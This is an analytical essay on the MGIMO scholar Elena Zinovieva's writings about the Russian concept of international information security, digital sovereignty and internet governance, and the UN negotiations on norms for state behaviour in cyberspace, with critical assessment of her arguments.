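# Elena Zinovieva on artificial intelligence, international information security and digital sovereignty

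## Elena Zinovieva and the Russian concept of international information security

Elena Sergeevna Zinovieva is a Russian political scientist who studies how states compete over digital technology and try to agree on rules for it. She works at MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and writes mostly in Russian. Her main subject is international information security, a Russian term for protecting states and the international order from harmful uses of digital technology. The term covers harmful content as well as attacks on computer networks, and most of the dispute over it is about content.

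### Her posts, and the ministry behind them

When Zinovieva published *Future Trends of Formation of the International Regime on the Provision of Information Security* (2016), she was an associate professor in MGIMO's department of world political processes and held a candidate's degree, roughly a PhD. By the end of 2023 she had the higher Russian doctorate and was a full professor in the same department, according to *Our Authors*, the contributors' list in the journal International Processes. The list also includes her post as chief researcher at MGIMO's Neurolaboratory. She has also been deputy director of the university's centre for international information security, but the list omits that post, so she may have left it. *Cyber Diplomacy amid Intensifying Great-Power Competition* (2024) lists HSE University in Moscow as her second affiliation.

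MGIMO belongs to the Russian foreign ministry, which negotiates on the subject Zinovieva studies and has a department for international information security. In November 2026 the department's deputy director, Ernest Chernukhin, told the press that Moscow remained open to talks with the West, as Kolinichenko (2026) reported in *Foreign Ministry: Moscow Is Ready for Dialogue with the West on Information Security*. Officials also write some of the scholarship. In *International Information Security*, Bulva (2024), then working at the ministry, described how the field arose.

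Zinovieva is not a spokeswoman for the Russian government. She usually identifies the official position as official, and she quotes Russian colleagues who see more common ground with the West than the ministry does. But her articles tend to end with advice to Moscow. She is a good guide to what Russia wants and why, but a weaker one to what the United States wants. In the 2016 article, her account of American interests relies largely on a list by the Russian analyst A. V. Bedritsky, supplemented with the Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy.

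### Information security and cybersecurity

Zinovieva describes the history of the term "information security" in *Challenges and Threats of the Global Information Society* (2015). The term entered international politics after the Cold War, at first as a name for technical problems in running computer networks, and its meaning then widened. She quotes Russia's information security doctrine of 2000, which defines the country's information security as the protected state of its national interests in the information sphere. The definition is not specific to computers, and the interests it covers are meant to balance the needs of the individual, society and the state.

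In Russian usage, international information security has two components. The technical one concerns equipment, software and data. The other, which Russian authors call psychological, political-ideological or socio-humanitarian, concerns the content that circulates on networks and its effect on public opinion. China sides with Russia, while American and other Western diplomats prefer the term "cybersecurity", which covers only the technical component.

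The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states, applies the broad concept in its definition of information war. Its members agreed in 2009 that this is a confrontation between states that can aim to damage information systems, to undermine political, economic and social systems, and to destabilise society by influencing the population's psychology on a mass scale. Under this definition, a virus in a power station and a social media campaign can both be weapons of information war. Zinovieva reported in 2015 that NATO countries refused to accept that using social networks to disturb public stability was a security threat.

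Attempts to agree on vocabulary have mostly avoided the underlying disagreement. In 2011 the US-based EastWest Institute and an institute at Moscow State University agreed on twenty basic terms, including cybercrime, cyberattack and cyberwar. Zinovieva points out that the list follows the narrow approach and leaves out the social side. At the United Nations, where talks on the subject began with a Russian initiative in 1998, diplomats settled on neutral phrases such as "ICTs in the context of international security" (ICTs are information and communication technologies). She calls this a fragile compromise, which seems right because each side can still interpret the phrases in its own way.

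### Three threats and a further one

Russian authors classify the dangers by the actors' aims into a "triad" of military-political, terrorist and criminal threats. Zinovieva adopts this classification.

The military-political threat is one state using digital means against another. Her standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that struck Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010. Her 2021 monograph places the attack at the Bushehr power station, but the main target was the uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Her example of the psychological side is the five-day war over South Ossetia in August 2008, which she thinks showed how much depends on working with public opinion at home and abroad. Her example of terrorism is the Islamic State group, which used the internet for propaganda and for planning attacks. Crime, such as attacking a bank's systems for money, is the most familiar of the three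 threats.

Sorting threats by aim means that the same intrusion into a bank is a crime if the intruder wants money, terrorism if the intruder wants to cause fear, and a military-political act if a government wants to weaken a rival. An investigator must therefore know who did it to know which threat it was. Zinovieva stresses in nearly everything she writes on the subject that it is hard to find out who was responsible.

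She adds to the triad the threat that a state may use its technological dominance to apply political pressure, which requires no intrusion into another state's systems. In the 2016 article she mentions the accusation that the United States was shutting the Chinese company Huawei out of world markets. She also returns repeatedly to ICANN, the non-profit organisation under American law that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. These concerns lead easily to digital sovereignty, a state's claim to govern the networks and data on its own territory. The worry about dependence is reasonable, but treating it as a matter of "security" stretches the term a long way, because a country can come to dominate a technology simply by being good at it, and the term does little to clarify when an advantage becomes pressure.

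### Why there was no agreement: the articles of the 2010s

In her articles from the 2010s, Zinovieva tries to explain why there is no global agreement on information security. In *Analysis of Russian Federation Foreign Policy in the Field of International Information Security* (2014), she reviews the proposals Russia had been making since 1998 and defends their two main aims, rules of conduct for states and the demilitarisation of information space. Her main argument is the risk of escalation. She writes that more than 130 states are developing programmes for cyberwar, though the figure is rough, since a year later she put it at more than 120. Because attacks can be devastating and are difficult to trace, she argues, the victim may strike back, even with conventional weapons. One might add that it may strike the wrong country.

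In *International Cooperation to Ensure Information Security* (2014), Zinovieva proposes that an agreement on information security should learn from other high-technology fields, such as space. By 2016 she thought the closest parallel was the regime against the proliferation of weapons. Both comparisons are strained because, as she notes herself, information weapons are fairly easy to get, attackers are hard to identify, and offence has the advantage over defence. Inspectors can count launchers and centrifuges, but nobody has a comparable way of counting malicious code.

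Zinovieva's fullest account of countries' positions is in her 2016 article. The United States leads in the technology and so does not want rules that would limit it. Russia wants rules, above all non-interference, under which each state governs its information space by its own laws. China wants much the same, though she finds it more inclined to wait and see. The EU countries are in between but lean towards the United States, because of NATO and because the European and American internet economies depend on each other. She saw Germany and France becoming more independent after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

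This argument attributes states' positions to their relative capability, with the leader wanting freedom of action and those behind wanting rules. It explains the American and Russian positions rather well, but the European position less well. EU countries also trail the United States, yet by her own account they were becoming more open to rules of conduct while still rejecting digital sovereignty. Something besides relative strength must explain their position, presumably a different view of how far governments may control speech.

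She then borrowed a scheme from the theory of international regimes, in which states set an agenda, negotiate, and put the result into practice. She judged that information security was still at the agenda stage. States usually move on to negotiation when an acute crisis convinces all of them that they are vulnerable, and none had occurred. She advised Russia to build regional regimes in the meantime, through the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance of post-Soviet states, and possibly through the Shanghai group. Nine years later, Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025), in *Formation of the International Regime in the Field of Information Security*, still treated the regime's formation as an open question.

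Another article from about the same time, *Russia's Capabilities in the Global Information Society*, helps explain why diplomacy is so prominent in her work. Zinovieva rates Russia as a global power in the military and diplomatic dimensions of the information sphere, and as a regional player in the economic and cultural ones. This gives Russia good reason to prefer negotiating treaties to competing through platforms.

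### The 2021 monograph and its reviewer

Zinovieva brought these themes together in a 280-page 2021 monograph, *International Information Security: Problems of Bilateral and Multilateral Cooperation*, which extends a book she published in 2013. Dmitry Fatykhov reviewed it chapter by chapter in *Theoretical and Practical Aspects of International Information Security under Current Conditions* (2024). He was a degree candidate in her department at the time, which is a reason to discount his praise slightly and perhaps to give his doubts a little more weight.

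The book starts from a rejection of technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change by itself. Zinovieva had argued the point at length in *Conceptualising International Science and Technology Cooperation in World Politics* (2018), where she sided with social constructivism, the view that technologies and social relations, including politics, shape each other. In her view, control of key technologies brings political influence, but political interests determine the direction in which those technologies develop.

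She applies the same idea to threats. Governments are what theorists call securitising actors, meaning that they decide which problems count as security matters and how to respond. "Cybersecurity" and "information security" are then rival definitions of what counts, and cooperation stalls because the two camps are trying to protect different things. Yet they share much of what needs protecting, including undersea cables and the domain name system, which are largely in private hands and which no single state can keep safe. It is also unclear how international law on territory, aggression and the use of force applies to an attack through a network.

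She proposes universal conventions, a central role for the UN, a clear duty not to attack critical information infrastructure, and the transfer of internet governance to UN bodies, chiefly the International Telecommunication Union. Until then, states rely on smaller agreements. The Shanghai group's agreement of 2009 was the first in the field that its parties both signed and ratified, and Russia has bilateral agreements with China, India and South Africa. She counts BRICS and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, as forums where most members support the Russian call for common rules. *Alimov Described Russia's Views on Information Security* (2026) reports a similar claim by the Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov, who told RIA Novosti in October 2026 that Russian views coincided with the approaches of the ASEAN countries. ASEAN's members might describe their position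 differently.

If governments construct threats in line with their interests, then the broad Russian concept is also a construction, and the theory leaves open whose interests it serves. According to Fatykhov's summary of the book, the narrow American definition probably left Washington free to run psychological operations abroad, but the summary includes no similar discussion of Moscow's interests.

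Fatykhov recommends the monograph as a comprehensive survey and a starting point for deeper work, and he thinks the fighting in Ukraine confirmed several of its forecasts about autonomous weapons. The first of his two doubts concerns Zinovieva's separation of information infrastructure from traditional infrastructure, and of information weapons from conventional ones. He argues that drones, networked command and sabotage have blurred these distinctions. The Nord Stream gas pipelines, blown up in September 2022, lie in the same waters as the fibre-optic cables that serve Kaliningrad. He accepts her view that large-scale attacks of this sort are unlikely, but thinks a few well-placed ones could do serious damage.

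Fatykhov also doubts Zinovieva's hope that the United States might give up its leading role in internet governance by the UN summit planned for 2025. He finds it too optimistic, given relations between Washington and Beijing. In the 2016 article, she had thought it highly likely that the United States would yield earlier, at a summit planned for 2020.

Her edited books need more care because other people wrote most of their contents. She and Andrey Krutskikh, who has been the Russian president's representative for international cooperation on information security, co-edited a volume on Russia's approaches to the subject. She co-edited *Digital International Relations* with Andrey Baykov. She also edited *Information Security: The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the papers of a conference at MGIMO.

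### Does the broad concept license censorship?

The main objection to the Russian concept is that a government allowed to treat content as a security threat can treat its critics as a threat too. Zinovieva reports this objection fairly, writing that the United States and the EU long refused even to discuss the rules of conduct Russia proposed because they saw them as an attempt to restrict freedom on the internet and introduce censorship.

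Critics who suspect that "information security" means protecting governments from their citizens can cite her own articles, which offer little to counter that view. She claims that one benefit of a regional regime would be to remove the threat of "colour revolutions" inspired through social networks and new media. Protest movements of this kind brought down governments in several post-Soviet states. In the article on Russia's capabilities, she lists China's system for filtering information at the border among the things that make China a pole of power.

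Defenders of the concept can reply that Russia's 2011 draft convention obliges states to protect free speech online and forbids them to restrict citizens' access to the information space. But the draft also allows restrictions "to protect national and public security". Zinovieva rightly calls this an important proviso. The government that wants a restriction also decides whether security requires it, so it can use the exception to avoid both obligations.

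A stronger reply is that Western governments now worry about content too. Zinovieva argues in the monograph that after the allegations of foreign interference in the 2016 presidential election, the US government accepted a broader reading of information security and wrote it into its National Security Strategy. This counts against the claim that only authoritarian governments see a danger in content, but it doesn't justify the concept as Russia defines it. One can object to a foreign state covertly running fake accounts without objecting to citizens who read foreign news and then protest. The Russian-Chinese agreement of 2015, as she describes it, lists the use of digital technology to undermine "political and economic stability" among the shared threats, and those words could cover a peaceful opposition movement.

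Narrower rules on content may be easier to defend. In November 2026 Chernukhin called for international law to deal with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, citing fakes of foreign minister Sergei Lavrov as an example (Aleshin, 2026, *Russian Foreign Ministry: International Law Should Protect against Deepfakes*). A ban on impersonating a minister could depend on whether the recording is genuine, which is far easier to check than whether it threatens stability.

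## Digital sovereignty and the division of the internet

Zinovieva sees digital sovereignty as the obvious response to dependence on foreign technology, and she thinks many states are now pursuing it. This is dividing the internet, though she doesn't expect it to split completely.

### National segments of a connected network

In the first part of her article on cyber diplomacy, Zinovieva argues that events have disproved the idea of an internet without state borders, which many people held in the 1990s and 2000s and the United States promoted abroad. She submitted the article in October 2022, although the journal's layout dates it to 2024. Her strongest evidence comes from Adam Segal and Gordon Goldstein, who wrote in 2022 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the open, reliable and secure global network Washington wanted did not exist and probably never would.

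States and regional organisations are marking off their own segments of the internet. Zinovieva's word for this, *ogorazhivanie*, is also the Russian name for the enclosure of common land in England. China was first, with a policy she dates to 1996. The best-known product of that policy is the Great Firewall, which filters traffic entering the country. The EU has more recently started programmes for technological and digital sovereignty, and Russia has made such sovereignty a national task.

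She explains the motives more fully in an article with Bai Yajie, a postgraduate at MGIMO, for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. They write that the turning point was the Arab Spring of 2011, which showed "the vulnerability of political regimes to external information influences". Governments then began to control what crossed their borders through social networks. They also wanted to protect power grids and other critical systems from attack. Zinovieva and Bai treat both keeping governments in power and protecting infrastructure as matters of security.

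Their definition of digital sovereignty requires control over the country's links to the outside, domestic software and hardware, strong platform companies, and the ability to make routers, chips and other microelectronics. They concede that this is very broad. It is hard to name a state that fully meets this standard, since even the United States relies on chips made in Taiwan. Digital sovereignty is therefore better understood as a matter of degree.

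Zinovieva also argues that the segments are still connected. Supply chains for equipment, software and content cross borders, and so does a growing volume of data. But rivals can cut these connections. A country that buys its chips abroad can lose them to an export ban, and a company that depends on foreign customers can lose its market. Zinovieva and Bai cite the American measures against the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE and the apps WeChat and TikTok. On this account, interdependence doesn't ease tension among the great powers, because it gives each of them a means of pressure and gives the others a reason to build their own technology, which divides the network further.

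She is less careful with the word "fragmentation". In the same article on cyber diplomacy, she also uses it for the splitting of audiences, which means a diplomat must address patriots, human rights campaigners and opponents of vaccination separately. This is different from the division of the internet, because it happens inside countries and recommendation algorithms can produce it without any firewall.

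### Digital borders and critical geography

In *Formation of Digital Borders and Information Globalisation* (2022), published in the Russian political science journal Polis, Zinovieva tried to explain how borders and connection can grow at the same time. She uses critical geography, an approach that treats territories and borders as things people make and describe in ways that serve somebody's power. A river, for example, is a frontier only because somebody decided that it was. Similarly, it is a political act to call a filter on an internet cable the edge of a national information space and the traffic on the far side foreign.

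Zinovieva distinguishes two levels of digital border. The discursive level is how governments talk about borders and justify them. At this level, borders reflect that governments have come to treat information as a security matter and that power is shifting from one dominant state to several. What she calls the ontological level is what borders are for in practice. They mainly protect against threats to information security, and they also give power to whoever controls them.

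Zinovieva argues that countries remain connected online because states want the economic benefits of a global network and companies, seeking more customers, build digital spaces that cross borders. She concludes that digital borders do not mean the end of information globalisation.

The conclusion may be right, but one argument for it is weak. Zinovieva holds that digital borders are penetrable because they are social in nature. Prison walls also result from social decisions, and they still keep people in. How much gets through a digital border depends on the filtering equipment and the penalties for evading it, whatever the border's social origins. The growth in data flows is better evidence, but the figure covers all traffic, so video and company backups can raise it every year even while a government blocks every foreign newspaper.

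Hulvey and Simmons's *Borders in Cyberspace* (2025) gives some support to Zinovieva's claim that borders express power as well as protect against attack. It counts content removal, website blocking and the routing of traffic as "cyberborders", and finds that efforts to control digital information correlate robustly with a state's "border orientation", roughly how committed it is to controlling its borders in general. If digital borders were only a response to hacking, one would expect them to vary with hacking. The correlation can't settle the cause, but it fits her discursive level better than her ontological one.

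### Who keeps the list of names?

Zinovieva's most concrete example of dependence is the coordination of internet names and addresses. She discusses it in her chapter of *Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Diplomacy* (2023), a report she edited.

Computers find one another by numerical addresses, while people use names ending in, for example, .com or .ru. For names to lead to the same addresses everywhere, the whole network has to share one master list of the servers responsible for each ending. Public Technical Identifiers, an American non-profit affiliated with ICANN, processes changes to that list and hands out blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries. Most of this work is clerical, but if .ru were removed from the list, most of the world would gradually become unable to reach .ru sites by name, even if the sites' servers were still running.

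Zinovieva's concern is that the organisation is registered in the United States and subject to American law. A court or sanctions office in Washington could in principle give it an order that no Russian authority could overrule. She reports that Russia wants its work moved to the United Nations or to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. China has had a similar worry. Zinovieva and Bai list four principles that Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Chinese firewall, put forward in 2011. One is that no other country should control the root servers through which a country's segment of the internet is reached.

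The United States government gave up its contract for supervising these functions in 2016, handing oversight to ICANN's international community of companies, engineers, governments and users. This was a real concession, though Russia had wanted a transfer to the UN. In the same year, an American appeals court refused to let people with judgments against Iran seize the country's .ir domain. At the end of February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, and ICANN refused in early March. That was as strong an occasion as any for using the power Zinovieva fears. She could fairly answer that Russia was relying on the restraint of an American organisation and that the Iranian case could have gone the other way. Moving the list to a UN agency would remove the American jurisdiction, but it would also expose a clerical function to bargaining among almost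 two hundred governments, some of which would like to use it against one another.

Zinovieva lists the principles that Russia invokes: states have equal rights in governing the internet, they may not use internet access as leverage against other states or restrict the internet on another state's territory, and each has a sovereign right to run its own segment. Together, these principles would forbid anyone to cut off Russia's internet access but would allow Russia to disconnect its own users.

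The question of who decides also arises at the Internet Governance Forum. The forum grew out of a UN summit held in two stages, in 2003 and 2005, and includes companies and civil society alongside governments. Zinovieva grants that this makes the discussion inclusive but says it makes decisions difficult. She then gives the Russian position that states should lead because only they have the legitimacy and the means to ensure security. She presents this as Russia's view and does not object to it.

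The claim about legitimacy is arguable, since many governments that would vote on behalf of their citizens never won a free election. The claim about means is hard to reconcile with her own work. According to the Polis article, business holds the global network together, and she has written elsewhere that much of the infrastructure is in private hands. States can forbid and punish, but companies run most of the cables and repair most of the software. A body of governments might reach decisions faster than the forum does but still need the companies to carry them out.

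### Can a sovereign internet stay open?

Zinovieva says that sovereignty need not mean closure. In the article on cyber diplomacy she supports this by citing two officials. Alexey Drobinin, the director of the Russian foreign ministry's policy planning department, wrote in 2022 that sovereignty went together with openness to the widest possible cooperation among equals. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, said that European digital sovereignty did not imply protectionism or self-isolation. Because both officials were describing their own governments' policies, their statements show that those governments wanted to be thought open but are poor evidence that they were.

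In an article with Bai, Zinovieva herself argues that digital sovereignty "does not entail restricted access but rather the manageable openness" of a country that cooperates while keeping its independence. Earlier in the article, she and Bai note that for a long time Russia, unlike China, did not limit access to Western platforms, but that it banned several of them in 2022. They call the bans another step towards digital sovereignty. This contradicts their claim that digital sovereignty does not entail restricted access, unless "manageable" means that the government may block whatever it chooses.

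Later events have made the problem worse for her. During 2025 the Russian authorities repeatedly shut off mobile internet across whole regions, saying this was a defence against Ukrainian drones, and drew up a list of approved Russian services that would keep working during the shutdowns. In August 2025 the communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, citing fraud and sabotage. From September, phones sold in Russia had to come with Max, a state-supported messenger. Some of this is wartime defence, and a country under drone attack may have good reason to switch off a mobile network for a night. The list of approved services is harder to explain as defence, because it separates the services the state allows from the rest of the internet.

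Russian scholars do discuss the drawbacks of digital sovereignty. Diskin (2026), in *The Dilemma of Security and Development in Public Governance of Digital Platforms*, describes a structural conflict between security measures, such as blocking and slowing down foreign platforms, and the needs of the digital economy, innovation and users' rights. Zinovieva and Bai had raised a similar conflict, citing the Russian analyst Ivan Safranchuk's remark that a dilemma between sovereignty and development had long shaped Russia's conduct abroad. They treat that dilemma as past, now that Russia understands the need for its own technology, but Diskin's account seems to describe the years since more accurately.

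The EU is also less open than Breton suggested. In *Evolution of the “digital sovereignty” concept in the EU* (2023), Romanova analysed EU documents and speeches and found that, despite their ambiguity, the traditional idea of sovereignty, with hard borders and exclusive control, had come to dominate them. She sees the EU narrowing its cooperation to like-minded countries. The EU also banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. But most foreign platforms remain available to Europeans, subject to European rules, which is very different in practice from a ban.

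Part of the trouble is that "sovereignty" has several meanings. Couture and Toupin (2020), in *What Does the Notion of "Sovereignty" Mean in the Digital World?*, found people using it for all kinds of independence, control and autonomy over infrastructure, technology and data. Their interest began with activist technology groups, who used the word to mean running their own tools, which is very different from what governments mean by it. Zinovieva considers only the state's version. When a government blocks a foreign messenger in favour of one it can supervise, it becomes less dependent on foreign companies but makes users more dependent on the state. Whether that counts as a gain in sovereignty depends on whether one means the state's or the user's.

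Her claim holds for policies that add domestic capacity, since a state can build its own systems and stay open. Russia's national payment system, which she and Bai count as part of digital sovereignty, kept domestic card payments working when Visa and Mastercard left in 2022, and Russia did not have to ban either company to build it. If Zinovieva had limited digital sovereignty to building such systems, the officials' assurances would be easier to believe. But she also includes control over content, which a state can hardly exercise without restricting access to something.

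### Shitkov's dissertation

Zinovieva was academic consultant for Sergey Shitkov's doctoral dissertation, *State Sovereignty under Conditions of Digitalisation* (2026), which he was due to defend in Moscow that March. Natalia Tsvetkova, one of the three official examiners, wrote the opening chapters of the 2023 report that Zinovieva edited. Shitkov states that his results have been used in expert work for the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the General Staff.

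Shitkov relies mainly on a distinction by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner, who separated four meanings of sovereignty. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside powers from a state's territory. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, domestic sovereignty is the effectiveness of the state's institutions at home, and international legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Shitkov argues that digital technology weakens Westphalian sovereignty, because data and foreign laws cross borders, and that states compensate by strengthening their control over cross-border flows and their own networks. He thinks Russia fits this pattern.

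This is a clear improvement on treating sovereignty as one quantity, because it allows one to say that Russia gained control over flows in 2025 without becoming any less dependent on foreign chips. Zinovieva and Bai wrote that Western sanctions had reduced the Russian IT sector's technological dependence, pointing to Russian education sites that replaced the American platform Coursera. Shitkov argues that states without access to advanced components are limited in their ability to maintain infrastructure, protect data and develop their own AI systems. Both claims can be true, but education sites are much easier to replace than chip production.

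Shitkov also claims to be the first in Russian political science to treat digital borders as a political institution. He defines them as the rules and technical mechanisms by which a state controls data flows, platforms and critical infrastructure. Zinovieva had already analysed digital borders in 2022 as both material objects and social constructs, so he mostly adds the word "institution" and legal detail. He pays particular attention to laws that apply outside the state that made them. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities obtain data that American companies store abroad, which conflicts with the EU's data protection regulation. That regulation also binds foreign companies. In such cases one state's digital sovereignty directly reduces another's. Zinovieva's emphasis on mutual respect for sovereignty tends to obscure this problem.

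On openness he is close to his consultant. He concludes from the cases of the EU, the United States, China and Russia that states exercise digital sovereignty by selectively regulating critical infrastructure and data, without absolute control. He also wants tighter control over data to come with ethical standards that protect human rights, a condition that Zinovieva and Bai do not set. He seems to have been undecided about whether sovereignty helps states to cooperate. In the introduction to the full dissertation, he writes that digital sovereignty is becoming a factor that complicates international cooperation. In the corresponding sentence of the published summary, he instead describes it as a subject on which states are to work out agreed norms.

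## Rules for states in cyberspace: the UN talks and her case against Western norms

States that govern their own segments of a connected network need rules for how to treat one another. In her article on cyber diplomacy, Zinovieva asks how such rules come about and why states haven't agreed on them. She uses the term to mean diplomacy aimed at settling problems in the digital sphere, above all by negotiating rules.

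### The life cycle of a norm

Her theory comes from the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in 1998 described a "life cycle" of international norms. A norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave, whether or not a treaty contains it. It first emerges when "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments to accept it. If enough governments do, the norm cascades, and other states adopt it partly because they don't want to look like outsiders. In the last stage, internalisation, states take the norm for granted.

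Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade when roughly a third of all states have adopted it, as long as these include the states without which the norm can't work. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which about sixty states supported in May 1997 and 124 signed that December. Zinovieva leaves out the tipping point, although it bears on several of her arguments.

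In her account, the United States was the norm entrepreneur of the early 2010s, promoting a borderless internet. Governments lost faith in that norm as social networks contributed to uprisings, polarised audiences and were used for information warfare. A new cycle has begun, with several entrepreneurs at once. Russia promotes sovereignty and the non-use of force, China promotes rules for managing big data, and the EU promotes its data protection regulation, which many countries have used as a model for their own laws.

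The theory suits the material well, but she overstates the American defeat. The norm stopped spreading, but its supporters hadn't given it up. The US government relaunched the open internet as a diplomatic cause in April 2022, six months before she submitted the article.

### Do the norms exist?

In her abstract, Zinovieva writes that no internationally recognised norms govern how states use digital tools in foreign policy, competition or confrontation. A few lines later she writes that a set of norms for responsible behaviour has formed and appears in UN documents. In the conclusion she writes that the basic norms are "already formulated" and that states disagree only about how to develop and apply them.

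These statements are hard to reconcile. She may mean that the existing norms are voluntary and the missing ones are binding, since she wants a UN document with legal force and regards it as an important step towards a cascade. But she defines norms as social standards that rest on shared expectations, and that definition includes voluntary norms. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov are more consistent. They accept that the UN norms aren't binding and argue that the lack of a treaty lowers their legitimacy, but they think the norms still add to stability by shaping what states expect of one another.

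A better solution, which she doesn't spell out, is that the statements concern different activities. The UN norms deal mainly with attacks on infrastructure, malicious software and help after an incident. They hardly touch covert influence campaigns on social networks, which are a large part of what she means by digital tools in foreign policy. The gap is real for these campaigns, and they are also the area where fear of censorship makes Western governments least willing to accept a rule drafted in Moscow.

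It is unclear how much making the voluntary norms binding would achieve. Zinovieva derives them from the UN Charter, which already binds every member. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the Charter's ban on the use of force, as the General Assembly found by 141 votes to 5. A treaty might still make breaches easier to identify. But Zinovieva was asking states to respect the Charter online eight months after the invasion, so she should have addressed the Charter's failure to prevent it.

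### From Russia's first proposal to the Global Mechanism

*International Internet Governance* (2025), a textbook that Zinovieva edited and wrote with eight co-authors, covers much of the history of the talks. It doesn't identify who wrote which part, but its pages on information security repeat her section of the 2023 report on diplomacy almost word for word.

According to the textbook, Russia first sought a joint appeal with the United States in 1998, asking other countries to compare views on military uses of ICTs and on terms such as "information weapon", but it eventually took the subject to the General Assembly alone. Little followed until 2004, when the UN convened the first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with members from fifteen countries. Six groups met up to 2021, the later ones with up to twenty-five members, and four of the six agreed on substantive reports. The 2013 group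 accepted that international law applies to the ICT environment. The 2015 group listed eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure.

The textbook gives the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) too much credit by presenting the 2015 norms as the code of conduct that SCO members had proposed in 2011. That draft asked states to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability, but none of the eleven 2015 norms asks for this.

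The next group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because its members disagreed over whether the right of self-defence applies to cyberattacks. Russia then proposed a body that any UN member could join. In December 2018 the General Assembly voted 119 to 46 for the Russian resolution that created this body, the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG). An American resolution set up one more GGE, and the two bodies worked in parallel.

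Zinovieva counts eleven norms in the 2018 resolution, both in the article and in the 2023 report. The resolution lists thirteen, as the textbook correctly says. She probably carried over the number from the 2015 GGE report. Her count misses a substantive change, because the Russian drafters had rearranged the list. They added to it a sentence from a separate part of the 2015 report, which said that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

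Both bodies reached consensus in 2021. Later that year Russia and the United States co-sponsored a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Zinovieva doesn't mention this resolution, which bears on her argument that Washington avoids universal rules.

The truce ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year Russia proposed a resolution that treated the OEWG as the main UN forum for rules. France, now with American backing, proposed the Programme of Action, a permanent body for carrying out the norms already agreed. (Zinovieva dates the original French and Egyptian proposal to 2018 in one place and 2020 in another; 2020 is correct.) Both resolutions passed. More than 150 states voted for the French one, and only a handful, including Russia and China, voted against it. More than a hundred states voted for the Russian one, but about fifty, most of them Western, opposed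 it.

These votes don't support her picture of Western initiatives as having little backing, since the French text received more votes than the Russian one. The totals also mean that at least fifty or so states voted for both, presumably because they wanted talks to continue and didn't much mind who proposed them. The textbook's claim that most countries support the Russian approach is true only in the sense that a majority voted for the Russian text.

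Her tone hardened in these years. She describes the Programme of Action fairly neutrally in the article and the 2023 report, but in the textbook she calls it a "substitution" of a forum convenient for the West, which would keep the talks moving towards legitimising the military use of ICTs.

Neither side got the body it had proposed. The textbook went to press in March 2025 with a pessimistic forecast for consensus in the OEWG, but in July the group agreed on a final report. On 5 December 2025 the General Assembly set up the OEWG's successor, the Global Mechanism, by resolution 80/16. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes it as the first permanent UN structure for cybersecurity in the context of international security. The agenda in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* follows texts that the OEWG agreed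 in 2024 and 2025. France had wanted a permanent body focused on practice, and Russia had wanted a state-run body that would decide by consensus and continue the OEWG's work. The Mechanism's full name also combines the title of Russia's resolutions, about ICTs "in the context of international security", with the French phrase about responsible state behaviour.

The first substantive session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements and offered a new plan for UN cyber exercises to train developing countries. Russia also wanted to improve the UN directory of contact points, which governments can use to reach one another during an incident. The directory began as a Russian initiative and is a useful measure that needed no treaty.

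NAIIS is a Russian association for international information security. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov describe its main task as helping to carry out state policy. In its report, NAIIS calls the chair's wish to involve non-governmental organisations "debatable", although it is one itself and had spoken at the preparatory meeting.

### A treaty on crime, none on conflict

Zinovieva recommends a gradual move from making norms to making law, with a UN convention on international information security as the goal. Russia first proposed such a convention in 2011, revised the text in 2021 and submitted a further version to the UN in 2023. Without a convention, she sees a "high probability" of the escalation she had warned of in 2014, possibly involving weapons of mass destruction.

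Events so far have not supported that warning. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov cite the American general Paul Nakasone, who said in June 2022 that US forces had conducted offensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine. Russia and the United States didn't go to war over them. Four years of intense hacking around a major war, with no treaty in place, suggest that governments are more cautious about this kind of escalation than she expected, though they could still misjudge a future attack.

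The convention has made little progress. Only a few governments, including Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, sponsored the 2023 version with Russia. Martynova (2024) calls the success of efforts to agree on universal rules for cyberspace "rather modest" in *"Journey Beyond Tomorrow"*, a study of how the law on the use of force applies to cyber operations that use AI. She expects voluntary instruments and private initiatives to take the place of a treaty.

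The UN talks on cybercrime, by contrast, have produced a convention. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on it, as Russia wanted, with the United States and the EU countries against. The Assembly adopted the finished text by consensus on 24 December 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and about seventy states signed there, including Russia, China and many EU members but not the United States. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force.

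The textbook presents the convention as a Russian success. Russia did start the process, but the negotiators narrowed its draft considerably, settling on offences such as illegal access to data, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. One passage in the textbook says the convention covers every crime committed with ICTs. Another correctly says that terrorism, extremism and trade in drugs and weapons are left to a possible later protocol. Human rights organisations still fear that governments will use the convention's powers over electronic evidence against critics.

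Crime is the only one of the three threats in Zinovieva's scheme on which states could agree to a treaty, because almost every government loses when criminals rob its citizens. She argues that this treaty proves a demand for new law in general, but her argument is harder to apply to military conflict, since not every government loses by having cyberweapons.

### Convenient forums and norms for allies

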